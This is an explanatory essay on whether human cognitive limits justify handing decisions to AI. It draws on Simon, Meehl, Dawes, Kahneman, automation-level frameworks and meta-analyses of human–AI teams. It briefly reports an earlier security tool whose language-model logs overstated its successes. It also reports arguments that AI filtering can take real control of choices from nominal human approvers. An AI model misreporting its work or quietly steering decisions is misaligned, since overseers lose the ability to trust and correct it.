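# When human cognitive limits justify delegating decisions to AI

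## What is the argument for handing decisions to AI because people cannot keep up?

Doctors, judges, security analysts and military officers often have more information about a case than they can read before they must act. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can read far more of it, and faster. Some scholars conclude that such decisions should be made by *delegation*, in which an AI system's decision takes effect without a person judging the case. Others want *decision support*, in which an AI system filters, analyses or recommends while a person makes the choice. Both camps start from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of choice by agents with limited knowledge, attention and computing power.

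### An ordinary case of overload

An emergency doctor often takes on three or more new patients an hour. That leaves about twenty minutes for each patient to read the record, take a history, examine the patient, order and interpret tests, give treatment, consult colleagues and write discharge instructions. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes on file at 730,968 emergency visits in one American health system between 2006 and January 2023. In 2006 the median patient arrived with 5 notes, or 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. At 250 words a minute, the median 2022 chart would take almost four hours to read. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports, and anything written at other hospitals.

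So doctors skim the patient's chart for a few minutes at most, which they call a "chart biopsy". They risk missing an earlier diagnosis, a current medication or a recent scan, which matters more when dementia or delirium keeps the patient from telling them about it.

Security analysts have similar trouble with alerts. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, studied the security operations centre of a large internet company, the team that watches its networks for attacks. The centre received thousands of raw alerts a day. After software removed duplicates and minor items, analysts still had to review hundreds, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine full shifts, every day.

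### The argument, step by step

The argument for delegation consists of three factual premises, an inference from them and a recommendation:

1. The information relevant to a decision exceeds what a person can process in the time available.
2. Ignoring relevant information makes the decision worse.
3. An AI system can process that information.
4. An AI system therefore makes a better decision than a person would.
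5. So the AI system should make the decision.

The word "relevant" in premise 1 needs care, because most of the information that overwhelms people is irrelevant. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large centre where about one in ten thousand daily alerts related to a real attack. In adult intensive care, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of alarms require no action. The relevant part might be small enough for anyone to grasp, but people can't identify it without going through the rest, which takes more time than they have.

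Premise 2 likewise concerns only the part that matters. Ignoring the rest may do no harm. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that switched off about 13,000 non-critical prescription alerts a month and saw no significant change in its doctors' prescribing. But ignoring the wrong item can do serious harm. Li and colleagues cite Toll Group, a logistics company that suffered a ransomware attack in early 2020 and failed to find out how the attackers had got in. In May it was attacked again, and the attackers took 200 gigabytes of data. In medicine, Patterson and colleagues cite earlier research in which access to past records improved emergency doctors' diagnoses.

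Li and colleagues' own system, SherAgent, is a good example of premise 3. It uses a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to trace an alert back through a company's logs to the point where the attack began. An investigation takes under four minutes and costs less than $0.10. Over several months of live use, the system handled 53,849 alerts, and spot-checks of 980 cases found more than 96% of them correct. The company's previous tool also relied on a language model, but its logs recorded far more successes than it actually had. When Li and colleagues checked its reports by hand, 64.7% were correct. "Process" in premise 3 therefore has to mean getting the information right as well as getting through it.

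The argument needs two assumptions that are not on the list above. Step 4 moves from processing information to making decisions, which follows only if whoever takes in the information better will also choose better. Step 5 moves from who decides better to who ought to decide, which follows only if the quality of the decision determines who should make it.

### Who has argued this way

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributes a very short version of the argument to "dataists". John Fanning summarises their view in *The Future's Bovine* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018): people can no longer cope with the flow of data, so work will go to algorithms with far greater capacity than the brain.

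Felin and Holweg write in *Theory Is All You Need* that "many scholars" see human bias and bounded rationality as grounds for replacing people with AI, even in strategic decisions. They quote Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, who wrote in 2016 that algorithms already draw better insights from data than most people do, and that the gap will only grow. Felin and Holweg reject this view. They argue that people form theories about how the world works and then look for data that nobody has yet collected, which is different from making predictions with existing data.

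The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on human judgment, makes the bluntest recommendation in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019): "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." The text is a lightly edited talk from September 2017, and some citations date it to 2018.

Kahneman's main reason, however, was *noise* rather than the volume of information. By noise, Kahneman meant that people who see the same thing twice respond to it differently. The evidence came from studies in which clinicians made a large number of predictions and a simple equation was built to predict each clinician's judgments, without reference to what actually happened. The equation predicted what happened better than the clinician did. It uses no information that the clinician lacks, but it applies the clinician's own rule the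 same way every time. Kahneman inferred that even a mediocre algorithm can beat a person by removing the noise, and that where no algorithm can take over, people should imitate one by following a fixed procedure. Other speakers at the conference had wanted to reserve for people the job of deciding which outcomes are worth having. Kahneman saw no reason to, and thought that a program that had observed a person's choices would make better choices for that person.

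In business, the argument tends to appear as an explanation of why firms buy AI. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, traces it through several decades of management theory. The argument is that managers have little attention to spare and little capacity to find and evaluate options, and that a firm can relieve this shortage by delegating cognitive work to an outside system.

Military commanders cite both the volume of data and speed. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools helped the force "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and cut some processes from hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a team of 20 using the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled targeting software,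 did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003.

Cooper accepted the first three premises but not the conclusion, saying that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Patterson and colleagues also stop before the conclusion. They show that no doctor can read the charts and ask for tools that filter and summarise them, but they do not propose that software should treat the patient.

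### Four stages of a task

Dividing the task into stages makes the difference between these positions easier to see. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. The table applies these stages to the emergency department.

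| Stage | Example | Under decision support | Under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting notes, test results and vital signs | AI | AI |
| Analysing it | Summarising the chart, estimating the risk of a heart attack | AI, with the doctor | AI |
| Choosing | Admitting the patient or sending them home | Doctor, perhaps with a recommendation from the AI | AI |
| Acting | Entering the order, giving the drug | Staff or a machine, on the doctor's order | Staff or a machine, on the AI's order |

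The two arrangements differ in the third row, which is whether a person judges this patient before the choice takes effect. In either arrangement, a nurse may give the drug and an AI system may read the chart.

A designer can also automate any stage a little or a lot. For the choosing stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upward it acts without asking, and the levels differ only in how much it tells the person afterwards. Levels up to 5 are decision support, and levels 7 and above are delegation. Level 6 could be either, depending on whether anyone uses the time to look at the case.

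The border is less clear in practice than the scale suggests, because a person can approve a choice without judging it. Tony Bader, in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final decision, but the software has already determined which candidates or suppliers they will look at and in what order. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), call "decision support" a misnomer for most current medical tools, which present doctors with a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgment. Park argues that support for managers starts to work as "delegated judgement" when recommendations arrive ready for use, with a plausible justification and little time to question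 it. By the definition used here, a doctor who approves whatever the software proposes has delegated the decision, regardless of what the hospital's policy calls it.

### Which stages the premises concern

Premises 1 and 3 are about reading, sorting and summarising, which belong to the first two stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, gathering and analysis. The examples of nearly sixty thousand words of notes, hundreds of alerts a day, and targeting data that once occupied 2,000 people also belong to those stages. The conclusion, that AI should decide, concerns choosing and acting. A hospital could accept the claims about the length of its charts, buy software to summarise them, and leave the choice of treatment with the people who already make it. SherAgent itself works this way, automating an investigation and giving security staff a report on where the attack came from.

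Other arguments for delegation do apply to the later stages. One is noise, or inconsistent judgment. A doctor might admit a patient on Monday but send the same patient home on Tuesday, and a shorter chart would not fix that because the inconsistency is in the doctor's judgment. Speed can be another, when a person needs more time to choose than is left to act. Cooper's statement, however, was about the hours and days of preparation before a commander's choice.

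To conclude from the volume of information that AI should make a decision, one has to know how well the decision turns out when a person works alone, when the AI works alone, and when the person uses the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, an AI system working alone gets 85, and the doctor using the AI system gets 80. This is *augmentation*, which means that a person does better with AI than without it. It falls short of *complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, where a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In this example, the doctor using the AI system would have to get more than 85 cases right.

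Step 4 of the argument compares the AI system's 85 with the 70 the doctor gets alone, but the choice between delegation and decision support depends on how the 85 compares with the 80 the doctor gets with the AI system's help. With these figures, if accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital would do best to let the AI system decide. If the doctor and the AI system together got 90, the hospital would do best to keep the doctor, even though the AI system would still beat the doctor working alone.

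## How limited is human judgment, and does overload call for a machine to decide?

The argument for delegation begins with the claims that people cannot process all the relevant information and that they decide worse because they ignore some of it. Herbert Simon made the first claim central to the study of choice in the 1950s. He asked how people manage to choose as well as they do despite this limit, and did not conclude that they should stop choosing.

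### Settling for good enough

When Simon published *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955, economic theory assumed that people know their options, can put a value on every outcome and can work out which option is best. Simon objected in the paper that nobody had evidence of people making these calculations in choices of any complexity. His account of bounded rationality grew out of that objection.

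Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who counts any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before hearing the next. The seller then needs a sensible threshold and has little use for a ranking of every possible price. Simon soon named this approach *satisficing*, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping.

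Simon estimated that sixteen moves in chess, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. A player who looks for a clearly winning position, and then checks only the opponent's possible replies, examines far fewer, under 100 in the two positions Simon tried.

A person can ignore nearly everything and still choose well. How well depends on where they set the threshold for accepting an option and on which options go unexamined, and the loss can be large. Chess programs now beat every human player, partly because they examine so many more positions. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that Simon's work on bounded rationality does not rule out doing better with more knowledge or computing power. AI might ease the limit on computation but leave others, such as uncertainty about what the decision is supposed to achieve.

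### Simon's own remedy for overload

In a 1971 essay on organisations in an "information-rich world", Simon argued that abundant information makes attention scarce, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the burden of information therefore falls on whoever has to read it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces the comparison he started from. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce.

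Organisations tend to overlook how much attention it takes to read more information. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's story of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could read the extra messages.

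Simon's remedy was a system that takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention* quotes him calling this an "information condenser" and telling designers to consider first how much information it would keep away from other people. The system could store material they would otherwise have to receive, or turn it into something quicker to read.

Many AI tools would fail this test. The median emergency chart in 2022 was 58,662 words long. Software that cut it to a 600-word summary would remove about 99% of the reading, provided the doctor could rely on the summary. But software that adds a risk score, three alerts and a page of explanation to a chart the doctor must still read makes the overload worse.

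An information condenser helps gather and analyse information. Simon thought a management information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, a goal that still leaves the decision to the manager.

### What ten bits a second measures

Neuroscientists Zheng and Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

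They reached the estimate by reviewing almost a century of measurements. For each activity, they asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist strikes but not how hard. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which they cannot predict.

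| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits to specify the arrangement, in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits to specify the order, in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

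The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all the estimates come from people acting through their own bodies on tasks with a fixed interface, so the rate might differ under other arrangements.

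None of this shows that people decide badly, because the rate measures how quickly a person chooses an action, not how good the choice is. Many important decisions also require very few bits. Choosing whether to admit a patient or send them home takes at most one bit, and picking one diagnosis out of a thousand takes about ten, or one second's worth at the estimated rate. The doctor's time goes to finding the relevant facts, which is harder when more facts matter or when they are poorly organised. The billion bits arriving at the senses are a poor guide to that difficulty, because most of them are irrelevant to the task.

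Zheng and Meister's own explanation is that 10 bits a second was enough for survival. Human ancestors lived where threats and opportunities changed slowly, and they needed the full rate only in the worst moments.

The limit on how fast people think matters more where events move faster than that. In the strategy video game StarCraft, human players can compete with programs on equal terms only if organisers limit how fast the programs act. Zheng and Meister expect that engineers will one day rebuild roads for machines that think at thousands of bits a second, and that it will then be as unwise for people to use them as it is for snails now. A doctor with twenty minutes and a long chart has time to make a decision but not to read the chart, so this argument from speed does not apply.

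### Formulas against experts

Stronger evidence about the quality of human judgment comes from studies comparing experts with simple formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl made these comparisons famous with a 1954 book. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, he examined the studies then available and concluded that they strongly favoured the formulas.

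The contests compare two ways of combining information about a person, such as test results, life history and interview ratings. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the clinical method as one in which someone thinks the information over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

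Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies comparing the two methods on human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A later preface to Meehl's book, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counts 136 studies and finds the clinician more accurate in no more than 5% of them, with the two methods about level in many of the others. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners over 56 years and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. The advantage of these methods is usually modest, but clinicians are very seldom more accurate, and a formula that only ties with an expert may still be cheaper to use.

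The formula does not even have to be a good one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Faculty members had rated each student on a five-point scale, from "dropped out" to "outstanding", some years after admission. Dawes compared three ways of predicting those ratings from what was known when the students applied:

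| Prediction | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's average rating | 0.19 |
| Formula with weights fitted to past students | 0.38 |
| Formula giving every item equal weight | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Both formulas used only a standardised test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. No method predicted the ratings well, since even the best formula, with a correlation of 0.48, accounted for only about 23% of the variation in them.

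Dawes also reports a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated how severe the disease was overall. Their ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they recorded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining that information.

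These doctors had found the useful information and had room for it in their notes, but they went wrong when they weighed one finding against another. That is nearly the reverse of the argument from overload, and a summary of their own findings would not have helped them much.

### Consistency, not volume

The formulas cannot have outperformed experts by using more information. Dawes searched for studies in which experts beat a statistical method when both worked from the same recorded items, and found none. The Oregon formulas used only three items, which a person can easily hold in mind, and two other studies Dawes describes used five and ten.

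The formulas were consistent. The noise Kahneman complained of was one person's inconsistency, but the term also covers variation between people who judge the same case.

Suppose four doctors predict that a patient will stay in hospital for 2, 4, 8 and 10 days, and the patient stays 6. Their average is exactly right, but each doctor is wrong. The usual measure of error is the mean of the squared errors, which here is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10. A formula that gives the same answer every time improves on this only if its answer is reasonably close. A formula that answers 7 days scores 1, but one that answers 10 days scores 16, which is worse than the doctors.

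The formulas that copy a particular judge, which Kahneman described, isolate this effect because they add only consistency. In one study Dawes cites, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test profiles to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, and the formulas copied from them beat 26 of the 29. The one published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers, who judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct and their formulas 72%. But the result can depend on how the data are prepared. When a second researcher adjusted some badly skewed financial ratios before building new formulas, 72% of those formulas beat the officers they came from.

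Noise is therefore a real argument for handing over a decision, but reducing it does not always require a machine. In the hospital example, averaging the four doctors' answers would have eliminated the error, but it would have required three more doctors.

Unlike an equation, a large language model may give different answers to the same input, which is why Park represents the model's recommendation in a given situation as a set of probabilities estimated from repeated runs. A hospital that wants an AI system to reduce noise would have to check that the system gives the same answer when given the same patient's data again.

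### When ignoring information helps

The Oregon results are puzzling because the formula that weighted the three items equally predicted better than the one with weights based on evidence about which items mattered most.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have built a research programme on results like this one, studying *fast and frugal heuristics*, simple rules that deliberately leave information out. One such rule, tallying, counts the reasons for and against, weighting them equally. Another checks considerations in order of importance and stops at the first that favours one option. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, contrast this programme with the better-known tradition of Tversky and Kahneman, in which psychologists came to see such shortcuts as sources of bias. For Gigerenzer, how good a shortcut is depends on the environment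 in which someone uses it. In some environments, it will be more accurate than a method that uses all the available information.

A method that learns from past cases picks up both real patterns and chance features of those cases. The more it has to estimate, the more chance features it picks up, which is called overfitting. *Model complexity* explains Dawes's finding largely as a result of overfitting. Equal weights are almost certainly wrong, but an unusual sample can't distort them because they aren't estimated from data.

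A small calculation shows how leaving out a relevant fact can improve a prediction. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay and is considering whether to include how far away the patient lives. Each step up on a distance scale truly adds 0.1 days. The hospital does not know this and has to estimate the effect from 20 past patients, and with so few, its estimate typically misses by 0.3 days. For a patient one step above average:

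- Using the estimate adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected squared error.
- Ignoring distance adds 0.1² = 0.01.

Distance is relevant, but the hospital still does better without it. The typical miss shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so at 180 patients it falls to 0.1 days and the two methods tie. With more patients than that, the hospital should use distance. Dawes gives a similar rule of thumb that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 past cases per item before they beat equal weights.

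This weakens premise 2, that ignoring relevant information makes a decision worse. The premise fails when there are few past cases to learn from and each fact is only weakly predictive. It gets stronger as the number of past cases grows, and AI developers often have a very large number to learn from. It also holds whenever a single fact is decisive. A doctor can safely overlook a weak predictor of how long a patient will stay in hospital, but not a severe penicillin allergy recorded two hundred pages earlier in the chart.

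Gigerenzer's results are no reason to keep people in charge, either, because a computer can tally as easily as a person can, and Dawes's equal-weight formula is a form of tallying. Fu and Sridharan built simple heuristics into an AI assistant that has to work out which object a person means by a request such as "place a fruit on the table". In simulated tests, the assistant consistently beat systems that relied on a large language model. The heuristics do show that a decision-maker may need much less information than is available, which makes it more realistic for a person to decide with a short summary or a checklist.

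### From filtering to deciding

A doctor facing a chart too long to read has a good reason to want someone or something to shorten it, but overload alone doesn't justify delegating the decision. Delegation is justified only if the AI system would choose better than a doctor who had read a good summary.

Comparisons of formulas with experts support that premise for decisions that come up repeatedly, draw on the same few pieces of information each time, and have an outcome that can be measured later. The formula would keep its advantage in these cases even if every chart were one page long, so the argument doesn't depend on overload. But the experts in these comparisons generally didn't see the formula's answer. Experiments on people using AI address the separate question of whether seeing it would have helped them.

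Filtering also gives the system some power over the choice. Park notes that when AI sorts cases and condenses documents, it shapes what reaches decision-makers. Drawing on economic work on authority in organisations, Park argues that a system that sets the options can gain real control while managers keep the formal right to approve. For example, a doctor still chooses what to prescribe, but may choose penicillin because an AI summary omitted the patient's allergy to it.

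Omissions can occur without an obvious error. Hill describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. At each step a doubt or an assumption can drop out, until "probably, if prices hold" has become "yes". Hill offers this as a theory and did not test it on real decisions. It suggests that length is the wrong thing to worry about, since a short summary can clearly state doubts that would be hard to find in a long report.

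Giving people all the information is no safer. The economist Martin Shubik, who replied to Simon in 1971, pointed out that a swindler can easily fool inexperienced shareholders by supplying full accounts with footnotes they do not understand. Caulfield explains that the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who also replied to Simon, wanted information to reach an organisation by several routes so that no single bottleneck could eliminate something important. A hospital might use a summary from the software and a separate list of allergies from the pharmacy. Two AI summaries of the same chart would offer less protection because different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing, as Hill warns. The hospital will learn what its summaries leave out only if someone regularly reads a sample of the charts in full.

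## Does a person with AI decide better than the AI alone?

A doctor using an AI system can see its answer and accept or reject it, which most of the experts who lost to formulas could not do. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person with AI does better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

### The average result

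*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Many tested more than one version of the task or the AI, so the experiments produced 370 results in total.

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the share of images classified correctly or the error in a predicted house price. To compare the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average). Hedges' *g* includes a slight correction because the difference would otherwise be overestimated in small experiments.

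Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (*g* = 0.64). For example, if doctors working alone averaged 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, a difference of this size would mean that doctors using AI averaged 76.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

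On average, people using AI performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gap of 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for *g* runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An organisation that cared only about the measured score would, on average, have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

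The results behind these averages vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in the second comparison came from something other than sampling error, so −0.23 does not predict the result at any particular hospital or office. They also found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, which may inflate the 0.64. They found no such signs for the −0.23.

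### Who was better to begin with

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. Where people did better, giving them AI raised performance by 0.46 over their unaided level. Where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 from the AI's level.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

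| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who accepted every AI answer about which hotel reviews were fake would have scored 73%. Participants sometimes overrode the AI, which lowered their accuracy by four points overall. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are bad at a task are also bad at noticing when the AI gets it wrong. Without the AI, participants scored 55% and could barely tell a fake review from a real one, so they had little basis for overruling it. In a bird identification task, by contrast, people who were good at identifying birds could often see that the AI's answer did not fit the picture.

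Assuming that a person's errors were unrelated to the AI's gives a rough estimate of how much there was to gain. Both would then be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5% of the birds (0.19 × 0.27), so someone who chose the right answer whenever either had it would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. With the AI's help, people gained 9 of the 14 points available above their own score on the birds. On the reviews, they scored 4 points below the AI, although 15 points above its score were available.

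When the AI was better at a decision than the person, involving the person tended to make the result less accurate than the AI's alone. Step 4 of the argument for delegation is about these decisions, so the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person in charge of them. The loss is easy to miss because people gained most from AI, 0.74 on average, when it was better than they were. A hospital with a very accurate AI system would therefore see its doctors improve, and might never find out that the system does better without them. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate how well their systems work, and recommended randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

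The results also depended on the kind of task. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically clear, although only 34 results concerned creative tasks, too few to rule out that the true gain on them is zero.

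Combining people and AI may work better for creative tasks because the work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22, but that figure comes from just four results.

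### People who never learn whether the AI was right

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these averages understate what people can do with AI, because most of the experiments gave participants no way to learn when to trust it. They examined how the experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis were set up. Participants typically came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and received no *outcome feedback*, meaning they weren't told the correct answer after each decision.

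Without feedback, a person has little basis for judging when to trust the AI. A radiologist who learns the diagnosis after each scan might notice that the AI does well on clear images and badly on blurred ones, and start to check the blurred ones more carefully. A study participant who judges 30 scans without learning any of the diagnoses can't discover this pattern.

Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues compared their results with the rest, again using the better of the two alone as the baseline:

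| Experiments | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference on average. This table suggests that the average may have hidden two opposite effects. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only people who can find out how reliable the AI is. An explanation may just make a wrong answer more convincing to everyone else.

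The evidence for this is thin. The 0.30 figure comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The interval for the gap between 0.30 and −0.31 also starts at zero. More importantly, no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks or recruit more motivated people. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the features recorded in the 2024 analysis, one at a time, but only an experiment that varies feedback could show whether feedback causes the difference.

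Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from quick, accurate feedback and badly from feedback that is late or noisy. If they are right, the case for keeping a person in charge depends partly on the job. A shop manager who orders too much stock finds out within weeks, but an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient had a heart attack the next day.

### Does generative AI change the result?

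The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older AI, such as image classifiers and prediction models. These gave an answer, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation, but people could not discuss it with them. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, can answer questions and revise its work.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis only for generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the analysis will update automatically as new experiments appear. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Both figures are similar to those for older systems.

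The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. As before, people gained more from AI that was better than they were. Combinations also did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the last finding as a lead for future experiments, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

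Medicine has much less evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that compared clinicians working with and without language models. In the two that measured accuracy, clinicians were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. Two others scored diagnosis and treatment plans and found a gain of about 5 percentage points, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates were still roughly 26% to 36%.

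In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not always outperform it. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, for instance, clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources and 82% to 85% with AI. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians using AI was not statistically significant. Most of the 140 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reported benefits from teaming people with AI, but they usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

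### Two experiments in which the pair won

In some recent experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with help from conventional optimisation software. Those who also had help from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, people without the model and the model without people. People soon see from the next period's demand whether a stock order was sensible, so they may be able to learn when to trust the model on this task.

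Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o alone.

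Llama alone gets 39% of questions right, which is less than people got without it, so copying its answers cannot explain why people did better with it. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what information the model had received better responses from it, though they were no better at solving problems without it.

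They then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

Conversation may therefore help people use AI without adopting its mistakes. But conversation alone is not enough, because people using generative systems in the 2026 meta-analysis still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Part of the gain may also come from people asking the model a better question than the researchers did when they tested it alone, and this may matter less with stronger models.

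### Sending each question to the better judge

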